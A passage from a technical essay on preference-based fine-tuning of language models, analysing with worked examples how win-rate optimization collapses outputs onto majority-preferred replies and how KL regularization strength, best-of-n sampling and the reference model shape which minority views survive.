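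The claim about random output is the weakest of the three. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A to B, the rest prefer B, and each is satisfied if they get the one they prefer. Always giving A satisfies a randomly drawn annotator with probability p. The proportional policy satisfies them with probability p² + (1 − p)², because its random choice has to match the annotator's preference.

| Share who prefer A | Always A | Proportional policy |
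|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 50.02% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

When preferences split unevenly between two responses, a lottery that gives each response as often as people prefer it disappoints more people than always giving the majority's choice. The increase in the share of people disappointed is exactly twice the lottery's loss in win rate. At a 75/25 split, the lottery disappoints one more person in every eight.

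In population 1, if the model always gives A, people get their last choice 49% of the time. A lottery that gives A 51% of the time and B 49% doesn't reduce that rate. People get their last choice 49.98% of the time, though these outcomes are spread over both camps instead of all falling on one. If the model always gives C, the reply that mentions both time and faith, nobody gets their last choice. Anyone who objects to people getting their last choice should therefore prefer C to the lottery.

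There are good replies to this, and they all depend on more than one draw. A user who dislikes the first answer can ask for another. If the policy gives the faith-based reply 49% of the time, a religious user who asks three times has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with zero under the collapsed policy however often they ask. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that, over repeated use, sampling from a mixture of policies counters a model's tendency to recycle the same few high-reward responses, and they think this matters most in creative work. Spreading the disappointment may also be fairer than concentrating it, even if the total rises slightly.

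Researchers use language models to simulate populations and to test survey questions before asking real people, and in these uses the goal isn't to please the reader. Sorensen and colleagues consider distributional pluralism crucial here. A simulated public that always gives the majority's answer is wrong. They also note that, in any use, a proportional model has a drawback. It repeats a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless developers first restrict it to reasonable answers.

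### One reply with several views, and replies that users can steer

Overton pluralism is the obvious alternative if randomness serves a divided public poorly. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, a single response qualifies if it combines all the reasonable answers. A policy that always gives the same even-handed reply has collapsed completely in the theorem's sense, but it may leave no view out. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports a suggestion that current alignment methods already suit this kind of pluralism, because longer answers tend to include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to produce responses that combine the reasonable answers directly. An earlier system combined a base model with several community-specific models and needed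 another model to merge their outputs.

However, maximizing win rate doesn't reliably produce a reply that mentions both views. That reply loses in population 1 and wins in population 2. Suppose a few annotators who rank C first, A second and B third join population 1, while its two camps keep their 51:49 ratio. C overtakes A once the newcomers make up about 2% of the total. Sorensen and colleagues expect Overton pluralism to emerge only to the extent that people prefer it, and note that people's liking for assertive answers may work against it. If it does, the theorem would favour a one-sided reply.

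An Overton reply requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance by giving a fringe view the same space as a mainstream one. The model could mention how much support each answer has, but Sorensen and colleagues say that current models struggle to do so. The approach also doesn't work when the reply must be a single word or one choice from a list, since it can't contain several views.

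Giving a reply that sets out both sides can conflict with distributional pluralism, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. If everyone in a population would answer a question from their own side, a model that matches the population's answers never gives such a reply.

Steerable pluralism adds the user's perspective to the prompt, so the model collapses to a single response for each perspective. In population 1, with each camp judging the replies it receives, this would raise the win rate from 0.507 to 5/6 (0.833).

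Pooled data don't record who preferred what, a problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, try to recover the groups without labels. Their motivating example is a robot that hands objects to people. Left-handed and right-handed people want opposite sides, but the data don't record anyone's handedness. The method starts with a pool of candidate policies and goes through the comparisons one at a time in random order, discarding the candidates that get each one wrong unless that would discard all that remain. When two comparisons conflict, the earlier one prevails, so repeating the process with new orders keeps candidates that agree with different groups. A new user can then select a policy from the resulting set by making a few choices. They prove that, without noise, each group's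 optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning roughly that no other policy agrees with all the same comparisons and more. That is a strong assumption, since real comparisons contain plenty of noise.

Steering also works poorly for a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant and so can't ask about it. The person who most needs the minority reply may be the least able to request it, and one sentence about the grant in everyone's answer would serve them better than any setting. Sorensen and colleagues add that broad categories can stereotype the people in them, and that members of a group chosen as the perspective may disagree with one another. Halpern and colleagues worry that personalization narrows what people read.

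These alternatives weaken the case against collapse but don't remove it. When a reply can be long, or users can say what they want, the problem is which single reply wins, and randomness adds little. Collapse itself is at fault when answers are short, when users give no hint of their views, or when people sample the model many times and pool the results, as in writing fiction, generating ideas or simulating a public.

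### Maximum win rate as a merit

Zhang and Ranganath see no fault in the same optimum. They call an objective win rate-consistent if the policy that maximizes it also achieves the maximum win rate. By this standard, collapse shows that the objective works. They count this consistency as one of the two theoretical benefits of optimizing win rate directly, the other being that any improvement in the objective improves the win rate. With a penalty for leaving π_ref, the policy approaches the maximum win rate only as the strength of the penalty goes to zero.

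They fault supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses for lacking the property. This method trains a model to imitate the responses annotators picked. Ideally, the trained model gives each response with probability proportional to its starting probability times its Borda score. In the 51/49 case with an even start, it gives A 50.5% of the time and B 49.5%, for a win rate of 0.50005 against the possible 0.505. Zhang and Ranganath show that the improvement over the starting model is twice the variance of the Borda scores, and that the method falls short of the maximum because it leaves probability on lower-scoring responses. Someone who wants the model to keep giving both replies would see that as an advantage, although the shares depend more on the starting model than on the annotators.

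The two sides disagree over a single condition in Zhang and Ranganath's proof about win rate, the one under which everything counts in proportion to how often it occurs. They call it prevalence-consistency and apply it to prompts, to opponents and to the model's own responses. Only the part about the model's responses matters for collapse. Let φ be any evaluation of a policy. The condition requires

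φ(a·π₁ + b·π₂) = a·φ(π₁) + b·φ(π₂), for any a and b that are not negative and add up to 1.

Every policy over finitely many responses is a mixture of policies that always give one response, with weights π(y). Applying the condition repeatedly gives

φ(π) = Σ π(y) φ(always y), summed over all y.

As with win rate, when the objective is the expected value of a score φ, some policy that always gives one response is optimal. This would be true even if φ measured politeness or length, so the argument so far doesn't depend on annotators' preferences.

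Their other condition, preference-consistency, allows any increasing function h to transform the preference probabilities. The choice of h can change which response survives, but only one survives unless there's an exact tie. In population 3, B wins if h leaves the probabilities unchanged. A wins if h is a steep S-shaped curve centred on one half, for much the same reason that it wins when developers keep only the majority's choice.

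Zhang and Ranganath defend the condition by saying that without it, an evaluation would weight preferences by a distribution other than the one the model generates from. That's a fair objection to scoring a model on a fixed list of pairs the model may almost never generate. But an evaluation can use exactly what the model generates and still break the condition.

Suppose a product shows each user two independent draws from the policy and the user keeps the one they like better. Let q be the probability of A. A person who prefers A is disappointed only if both draws are B, so the share of satisfied users is

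p·[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)·[1 − q²].

Its derivative with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best choice is q = p, the proportional policy. At 51/49 it satisfies 75% of users, and always giving A satisfies 51%. (Showing A and B side by side on purpose would satisfy everyone, so even here the lottery is second best.)

A concern for fairness can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues discuss Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of averaging them. A response worth 2 to everyone beats one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half, although the averages are equal. If a person's utility is the probability that they get their favourite of two replies, which is q for one camp and 1 − q for the other, the product over all annotators is largest at q = p. This holds only if we compute each person's expected utility under the policy before multiplying. If we instead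 compute a product for each response and then average over the policy's responses, the evaluation is linear again and a single response is optimal.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether fairness concerns what people can expect over many draws or what they receive in one. Zhang and Ranganath could answer that annotators compared single responses, so the data contain no evidence that anyone values variety, and giving it any credit requires an assumption from outside the data. That's true, but so does giving it a value of exactly zero. Assuming zero is reasonable for a person who asks once and judges the answer on its own, but much less so for a system that answers the same question for millions of people.

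Their view also affects the purpose of regularization. Zhang and Ranganath introduce the penalty because developers estimate preferences from limited data, and a policy can overfit the estimate. With the penalty, the optimal policy has the highest win rate of any policy at least as close to π_ref. On this account, the penalty guards against errors in p, so a developer who fully trusted the estimate would have no reason to keep the penalty, even if annotators split 51 to 49.

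## How regularization strength trades win rate against spread

The KL penalty changes the optimum from a single response to a mixture of all the responses the starting model can give. The regularization strength τ determines how concentrated that mixture is.

### The optimal policy with a penalty

Take any policy and move a little probability from response y′ to response y. Per unit moved, the win rate rises by w(y) − w(y′), and the penalty rises by τ times the difference between log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)). At the optimum no such move helps, so the gain and the cost cancel for every pair of responses:

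log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y′)/π_ref(y′) ) = ( w(y) − w(y′) ) / τ.

Only one policy satisfies all these equations:

π_τ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( w(y)/τ ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( w(y)/τ ), summed over all y.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula similarly for a general reward and notes that the penalty preserves the starting policy while tilting it exponentially towards the reward.

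To show that π_τ is the maximum, Azar and colleagues rearrange the objective. For any policy π,

W(π) − τ·KL(π‖π_ref) = τ log Z − τ·KL(π‖π_τ).

The term τ log Z is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. So π_τ is the unique optimum, and any other policy scores lower by exactly τ times its KL divergence from π_τ. Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives the same result from one equation about KL divergences. Dymetman notes that physicists know this distribution as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

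The logarithm in the penalty prevents collapse because log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) falls without limit as π(y) shrinks towards zero. Moving a tiny amount of probability back to a dropped response therefore always lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the win rate. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) calls KL regularization "a prerequisite for non-degenerate optimal policies". That is true of objectives that score one draw at a time, but the product described earlier, which shows each user two draws, has a mixed optimum without any penalty.

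As τ grows, w(y)/τ goes to zero for every response and π_τ approaches π_ref. As τ goes to zero, the probability of any lower-scoring response vanishes relative to that of the Borda-optimal one. If several responses tie for the top score, this limit divides the probability among them in proportion to π_ref, a tie-breaking rule that the unregularized objective lacks. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives both limits and notes that the top score is the highest among responses that the reference model can produce.

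### Two responses at different strengths

With two responses, the odds of A against B are the reference odds multiplied by exp((p − ½)/τ). If π_ref is uniform and annotators split 51 to 49,

π_τ(A) = σ(0.01/τ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

| τ | Share of A | Share of B | Win rate | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.5002 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.5023 | 0.111 |
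| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.5050 | 0.693 |

Raising the regularization strength τ from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the share of users who get the faith-based reply from about one in 22,000 to more than a quarter, and it lowers the win rate by only 0.0027.

The optimal policy's spread depends on how large the gap between the scores is relative to τ. With a 75/25 split, the gap is 0.25. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A 92% of the time, and at τ = 0.01 it gives B about once in 70 billion draws. So a value of τ that preserves a 49% minority can effectively eliminate a 25% minority.

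Azar and colleagues work out the case in which every annotator prefers A. A scores 0.75 and the other response 0.25, so A's probability is σ(0.5/τ), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. At τ = 1, the response that nobody prefers still appears 38% of the time. The penalty limits how fast any response loses probability, whether a minority prefers it or nobody does.

Replacing each split with the majority's choice before training produces the same two scores. At τ = 0.1, this raises A's share in the 51/49 case from 52.5% to 99.3%, with the same annotators and the same penalty.

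Small samples cause a similar distortion. When 80% of annotators prefer A, A's share at τ = 0.1 should be 95.3%. If only three people label the pair and all choose A, the estimated scores are the same as if everyone preferred A, and B's share falls from 4.7% to 0.7%.

The effect of τ on spread depends on the starting model, π_ref, as well as the scores. Suppose π_ref gives A only 10% of the time, and annotators still split 51/49. As τ falls, the optimal policy becomes more varied until it reaches an even mixture at τ = 0.0046, then concentrates on A. A smaller τ always moves the policy further from π_ref, even when it increases spread. If π_ref is uniform, a smaller τ always reduces spread, because the KL divergence then equals the entropy (the usual measure of a distribution's spread) that the policy has lost.

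### How much of a less favoured response survives

Z is an average of exp(w(y)/τ) over the reference policy, so it can't exceed exp(w*/τ), where w* is the highest score. Putting this bound into the formula for π_τ gives a floor:

π_τ(y) ≥ π_ref(y) · exp( −(w* − w(y))/τ ).

In the 51/49 case with a uniform π_ref, the floor for B is 45.2% at τ = 0.1 and 18.4% at τ = 0.01, while B's actual shares are 47.5% and 26.9%. A response's actual share is at most 1/π_ref(y*) times its floor, where y* is the top response. That factor is 2 in this case. If y* is rare under π_ref, the factor is large, and other responses may have shares far above their floors.

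A developer can use the floor to work out how large τ must be. A response keeps at least half of its reference share if its score is within 0.69τ of the top score, and at least 90% if it is within 0.105τ. To guarantee that B keeps at least 90% of its reference share, τ must be at least 0.095 at a 51/49 split and at least 2.4 at 75/25.

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder bound that applies to every response. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy raises or lowers each response's probability by at most a factor of exp(R/τ). Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, so the factor is at most e, or about 2.7, when τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000, so the bound guarantees little.

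These bounds need bounded scores, and Bradley–Terry rewards have no upper limit. If every annotator prefers A, the gap between the fitted rewards grows without limit, and Azar and colleagues point out that B then gets probability zero whatever the value of τ. This affects direct preference optimization (DPO), which relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption but trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They think ordinary RLHF suffers less because its reward models underfit, which keeps the rewards finite. Their own method, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the preference probabilities directly, so its optimum is π_τ and the lower bound on B's probability holds.

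In a test with three responses and three observed comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c, DPO put all its probability on a at every τ tested, while IPO kept a mixture when regularization was strong. The formula predicts this mixture from the Borda scores, which are 0.833 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.167 for c. With a uniform π_ref and τ = 1, it gives them probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

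They also trained both methods on the earlier four-response example, whose Borda scores under a uniform μ are 0.4975, 0.3775, 0.4375 and 0.6875. With a uniform π_ref, the formula gives these policies.

| τ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 22.0% | 23.3% | 29.9% | 0.514 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 11.7% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 78.3% | 0.638 | 0.649 |
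| 0.01 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | > 99.9999% | 0.6875 | 1.386 |

Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, IPO favoured response 4, as expected from the table, but DPO favoured response 1. They attribute DPO's result to the 99% of annotators who prefer 1 to 2. This explanation is doubtful because they prove in the same paper that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with Bradley–Terry rewards. Those rewards rank responses by Borda score, which puts response 4 first if all pairs are equally common. Uneven sampling of the pairs or incomplete training may explain DPO's result.

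Near an even split, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is about four times the Borda gap, so a developer who uses rewards instead of Borda scores needs a τ about four times as large to get the same policy.

### What an extra nat buys

Write λ for 1/τ. Differentiating the formula for π_τ shows that as λ increases, the probability of each response changes at the rate π_τ(y)·(w(y) − W), where W is the policy's own win rate. Responses that score above the policy's average gain probability, and those below it lose. Multiplying by w(y) and summing gives the change in win rate:

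dW/dλ = Σ π_τ(y) w(y) (w(y) − W) = Var(w).

This is the variance of the Borda scores under the current policy. As τ falls, the win rate rises at the rate Var(w)/τ². This rate is never negative, so lowering τ never lowers the win rate. In the 51/49 case, the variance is π(A)π(B)·0.01². It is largest at an even mixture and approaches zero as the policy collapses, so lowering τ further then gains almost nothing.

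*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a related formula for how the average of any response property changes from π_ref to π_τ. The change equals the covariance, under π_ref, between that property and exp(w/τ), divided by Z. If the property is 1 for faith-based replies and 0 for the rest, the formula gives the change in the share of faith-based replies.

A stance's share of the output need not move in one direction as τ decreases. In an earlier example, secular replies scored between 0.495 and 0.510 and faith-based ones between 0.480 and 0.512. If each stance makes up half of π_ref and its scores are spread evenly over its range, faith-based replies make up 48% of the output at τ = 0.1, 41% at τ = 0.01, 50% at about τ = 0.0027 and 78% at τ = 0.001. At larger values of τ, the shares depend mostly on average scores, which are higher for secular replies. At very small values, they depend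 on the highest-scoring wordings, and the best one is faith-based.

The cost in divergence follows from the same calculation. By the definition of π_τ, KL(π_τ‖π_ref) = λW − log Z, and Dymetman shows that the derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the average score, W. So the divergence grows at the rate λ·Var(w). Dividing the growth in win rate by the growth in divergence cancels the variance:

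dW/dKL = 1/λ = τ.

At the optimum, τ is the gain in win rate per additional nat of divergence from π_ref. At τ = 0.01, moving 0.01 nats further from π_ref raises the win rate by about 0.0001. In the 51/49 table, lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the win rate by 0.0021 and the divergence by 0.11 nats. The average gain is 0.019 per nat, which lies between the two values of τ, as expected.

When one τ applies to every prompt, the optimal policy moves away from π_ref on each prompt until the marginal gain in win rate per nat of KL divergence is the same for all prompts. At τ = 0.1 and with a uniform π_ref over two responses, its KL divergence from π_ref is 0.001 nats where annotators split 51/49 and 0.65 nats where they all prefer the same response.

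A developer can instead fix the divergence and let τ adjust. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports that developers often change the penalty weight during training to keep the KL near a target. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that, among policies within a fixed KL budget, the one with the highest expected reward is again the reference policy tilted exponentially by the reward. The budget determines the strength of the tilt.

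With a separate budget for each prompt, though, the size of the majority no longer affects the optimal policy. Suppose the budget is 0.111 nats and π_ref is uniform over two responses. The optimal policy gives A 73% of the time whether annotators split 51/49 for A or prefer it unanimously, because the effective τ is 0.01 for the split and 0.5 for the unanimous preference. Once the budget reaches ln 2 (0.693 nats), the optimal policy always gives A. If the budget instead applies to the average over many prompts, the size of the majority does affect the policy, since a single τ applies to all of them.

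A policy that always gives response y* has a KL divergence of log(1/π_ref(y*)) nats from π_ref. This is a larger obstacle for a language model than for the toy examples. For a reply that the reference model produces once in a million draws, the divergence is 13.8 nats. If μ and π_ref are the same, π_ref already has a win rate of ½ with zero divergence. The optimal policy can gain at most another ½, so its divergence is at most 0.5/τ nats. For any τ above about 0.036, this limit is below 13.8 nats, so the optimal policy can't always give that reply.

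### The best trade-off when annotators agree

Researchers usually simplify the problem to find the highest win rate achievable at a given divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, assume that μ equals π_ref, that each response has a true reward, and that the response with the higher reward always wins. They also assume rewards vary continuously, so ties never occur. The Borda score of a response is then the share of the reference model's responses that it beats, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under π_ref.

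With c = 1/τ, the optimal policy draws a response with score u in proportion to e^(cu). Integrating over u gives the best achievable win rate and the divergence it requires:

W = e^c/(e^c − 1) − 1/c

KL = c·W − log( (e^c − 1)/c ).

At τ = 1 the win rate is 0.582 and the divergence is 0.041 nats. At τ = 0.1 they are 0.900 and 1.30, and at τ = 0.01 they are 0.990 and 3.61. For small τ, the win rate is close to 1 − τ and the divergence is close to log(1/τ) − 1. Each tenfold cut in τ therefore removes about nine tenths of the remaining losses and adds about 2.3 nats of divergence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* notes that varying the regularization strength traces out the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence, which many training methods target.

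### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling can approach this curve without any further training. The reference model generates n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Increasing n has a similar effect to decreasing τ.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2025) explains the win rate by counting. The n candidates and the opponent's response are n + 1 draws from the same model, and each is equally likely to be the best. The opponent's response is the best with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). The highest of n scores uniformly distributed on [0, 1] has density n·u^(n−1), which gives a KL divergence from the model of log n − (n − 1)/n.

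| n | Win rate of best-of-n | KL (nats) | Best possible win rate at that KL | τ that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.193 | 0.676 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.804 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.889 | 1.204 | 0.890 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.06 |

Gui and colleagues find that best-of-n's win rate is always less than one percentage point below the optimum, with the largest gap at n = 2. From n = 4 on, choosing n is much like setting τ to 1/(n + 1). Yang and colleagues prove that any policy that stays within the KL budget and comes within ε of the best expected reward is within ε/τ nats of the optimal policy. This bound puts best-of-2 within 0.021 nats of the optimal policy.

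Such a small divergence can still leave noticeable differences in which responses survive. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, π_ref gives three responses, from worst to best, probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-2 gives them 9%, 72% and 19% of the time, while the optimal policy at the same KL gives them 12%, 65% and 24%. The win rates are 0.626 and 0.632. (The paper prints the scores as 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, but by its own definition they are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95, and the win rates here use those.)

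Drawing n responses for every answer takes a lot of compute, so Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate best-of-8 directly. DPO and IPO models with comparable win rates nearly doubled the average response length, which the estimated KL did not capture well. This is a reason to doubt KL as a measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The win rates come from a reward model that served as the ground truth, not from human annotators, so they don't reflect disagreement among people.

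Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model achieves an optimal win rate if n is well chosen. If n is too large, best-of-n increasingly selects responses that the reward model overrates. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks two typical responses, so reversing a 51/49 preference counts as much as reversing a unanimous one.

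### When there are only two responses

The formulas for best-of-n assume that the reference model almost never draws the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has two equally likely outputs and one always beats the other. Best-of-n gives the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy collapses onto the better output, and its divergence from the reference approaches log 2, or 0.693 nats. The usual formula for the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows without limit. At n = 10 it gives 1.40 nats, while the true divergence is 0.685.

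In the unanimous case, the win rate cannot exceed 0.75, the better response's score, because the opponent gives that same response half the time and those comparisons count as ties. With two responses, a policy is a single number, the probability of giving the better one, so best-of-n and the KL penalty lead to the same set of policies. Best-of-2 gives the better response 75% of the time, which is also the optimal policy under the KL penalty at τ = 0.46.

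Beirami and colleagues prove that both formulas are upper bounds and that they are accurate when each individual response is improbable. If no response has a probability above δ, the win-rate formula is off by at most (n − 1)δ/2 and the KL formula by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. These errors are negligible for long answers to open questions. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability, they found the KL formula loose even at n of about 20.

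### Why the curves need a ranking that nobody disputes

The curves also rely on the assumption that the better response wins every comparison, so a good enough policy can approach a win rate of 1. When annotators disagree, no policy can exceed the highest Borda score, which may be barely above ½.

Suppose responses still have an order, but only 51% of annotators prefer the higher-ranked response in each pair. Scores then run from 0.49 to 0.51 instead of from 0 to 1, and every gain in win rate shrinks by a factor of 50. Best-of-8 still moves 1.2 nats from π_ref because it depends only on the order, but its win rate is 0.508 instead of 0.889. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy also depends on the size of the score gaps. At τ = 0.11, which matches best-of-8 when annotators agree, it now moves only about 0.001 nats.

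In the grieving-user example, A and B are equally likely under π_ref and annotators split 51/49. Best-of-8 gives the faith-based reply only if all eight draws are faith-based, which happens 1 time in 256. The rate would be the same if annotators split 99/1. With the penalty at τ = 0.11, the faith-based reply appears 48% of the time at 51/49 and 1% of the time at 99/1.

When annotators disagree, best-of-n can also fall well short of the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Suppose a tenth of the reference model's replies contain an error that everyone dislikes, and annotators split almost evenly over any two of the rest. Removing the faulty replies raises the win rate to 0.55, with a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.1 nats. Optimizing with a KL penalty of τ = 0.1 does almost exactly this and leaves the rest of the distribution alone. Best-of-8 with a reward model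 that ranks the remaining replies by tiny differences also reaches a win rate of about 0.55, but its KL divergence is 1.2 nats. The extra 1.1 nats come from narrowing the range of acceptable replies, which barely raises the win rate.

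## Why a KL penalty does not reproduce the annotators' split

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(score/τ). A model trained this way can give the grieving user both replies, but how often it gives each one may have little to do with how many people prefer it.

### The starting model's spread

Suppose π_ref gives the secular reply A 90% of the time and the faith-based reply B 10%, perhaps because secular condolences are more common in its training text. Annotators split 51/49. Under the optimal policy, the odds of A against B are

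9 · exp(0.01/τ).

The exponential is greater than 1 for every positive τ, so A's share is always above 90%. It is 90.9% at τ = 0.1 and 96.1% at τ = 0.01. B's share is therefore always below 10%, even though almost half the annotators prefer B.

Write q for the starting model's share of A and p for the annotators' share. The policy matches the annotators only if

τ = (p − ½) / ( log(p/(1−p)) − log(q/(1−q)) ).

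If most annotators prefer A, a positive τ can reproduce their split only when q, the reference model's probability of A, is smaller than p, the share of annotators who prefer A. Even then, τ must be set precisely. With q at 10% and p at 51%, the matching τ is about 0.0045. At τ = 0.01 the policy gives A 23% of the time, and at τ = 0.003 it gives A 76% of the time. If the reference model already matches the annotators, training moves the policy away from their split. With π_ref at 51/49, training at τ = 0.01 raises A's share to 74%, because the win-rate term adds the majority's lead to a π_ref that includes it.

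When annotators split evenly between two responses, the scores are equal and the policy trained with the penalty keeps the starting model's proportions. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves that the probability ratio of any two responses with equal rewards stays what it was under π_ref, whatever the value of τ. If π_ref is 90/10 and opinion is 50/50, the policy remains 90/10.

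So it is only partly true that a KL penalty preserves diversity. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty keeps some of the base model's diversity if that model is already capable, but lowers training accuracy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse, but its proof shows only that every option keeps a nonzero probability, which can be very small. When π_ref is uniform, annotators split 51/49 and τ = 0.001, the faith-based reply has a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

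### A different τ for every split

A uniform π_ref removes the bias from the starting model, but a second mismatch remains. The formula for the matching τ becomes

τ = (p − ½) / log(p/(1−p)).

The Borda gap in the numerator never exceeds ½, while the log-odds in the denominator grow without limit as the annotators approach unanimity. The τ that reproduces their split therefore falls as the majority grows. The table shows this τ for four splits, along with A's share at three fixed values of τ.

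| Share of annotators who prefer A | Matching τ | A's share at τ = 0.25 | at τ = 0.18 | at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.25 | 51.0% | 51.4% | 52.5% |
| 70% | 0.24 | 69.0% | 75.2% | 88.1% |
| 90% | 0.18 | 83.2% | 90.2% | 98.2% |
| 99% | 0.11 | 87.7% | 93.8% | 99.3% |

Developers normally use one τ for all prompts. At τ = 0.25, the policy matches close splits, but on a 99/1 split it gives the less popular reply 12% of the time. At 0.18, it matches a 90/10 split but exaggerates a 70/30 split and understates a 99/1 split. At 0.1, it exaggerates all of these splits.

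### A perfect reward model with a biased result

Bradley–Terry rewards remove this second mismatch. The gap between two fitted rewards equals the log-odds of the annotators' split, so with a uniform π_ref, τ = 1 matches every split at once. Xiao and colleagues work on this scale, and their theory concerns the bias that remains. At τ = 1, the policy's odds are the product of two other odds:

odds under the policy = odds under π_ref × odds among annotators.

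If the starting model picks A 90% of the time and 51% of annotators prefer A, the trained model picks A 90.4% of the time. If 70% of annotators prefer B, it still picks A 79% of the time. It would reach an even split only if 90% of annotators preferred B. These figures assume a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. Earlier work often blamed such distortions on overfitted reward models or on combining many people's views into one reward, but Xiao and colleagues show that fixing the reward model would not be enough. They add that stopping training early can reduce the bias, but that the training objective is itself biased.

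They also argue that replacing KL with another divergence does not help. Their general formula leaves out a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and for divergences other than KL this constant doesn't cancel. Their conclusion still seems to hold. GX-Chen and colleagues solve the forward KL case, KL(π_ref‖π), with the constant included, and the result still multiplies π_ref by a function of the reward. In the 90/10 example with a 51/49 split and τ = 1, the optimal policy produces A 90.35% of the time under either direction of KL.

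Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse". If π_ref gives one of two responses all the probability, so does the trained policy, whatever the annotators prefer. A less extreme π_ref also distorts the split. When π_ref is 99/1 for A and 99% of annotators prefer B, the trained policy is an even mixture. They also use the term for collapse caused by a small τ. At τ = 0.1 and with a uniform π_ref, any response that more than 70% of annotators prefer gets over 99% of the probability.

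Raheja and Pochhi call the unregularized optimum "preference collapse" and also attribute mode collapse to KL penalties that are too strong. But a very strong penalty returns the policy to π_ref, so the resulting policy is collapsed only if the starting model already was.

Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from two starting models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared their probabilities. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were more evenly split. They suspect that length is responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Adding 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, makes a response about 120 billion times less probable.

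This experiment is good evidence about individual strings but weak evidence about opinions. Each long reply is improbable, but there are far more long replies than short ones. A model could give secular and faith-based comfort equally often even if nearly every pair of individual replies were split 99/1 or more unevenly. The bias also applies to stances, but the relevant odds there compare each stance's total probability over all wordings, which this experiment didn't measure.

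### Deriving a regularizer that matches

Xiao and colleagues then ask which regularizer would make the optimal policy match the reward model. Their target gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. They want this match only for prompts without a single correct answer.

Let R(π(y)) be an unknown bonus that depends on the probability of the response, and maximize Σ π(y)·(r(y) + R(π(y))). At the optimum, for every response,

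r + R(π) + π·R′(π) = constant.

If the policy matches the target, r equals log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant.

Because the target probability can take any value between 0 and 1, the equation must hold for all of them, so one can differentiate it:

π·R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0.

The first two terms are the second derivative of π·R(π). Integrating twice and dividing by π gives

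R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The average of C₂/π over the policy is C₂ times the number of responses, so the constants don't affect the optimum. The average of the remaining term, −log π, is the policy's entropy. The regularizer that matches the reward model is therefore an entropy bonus with a weight of 1.

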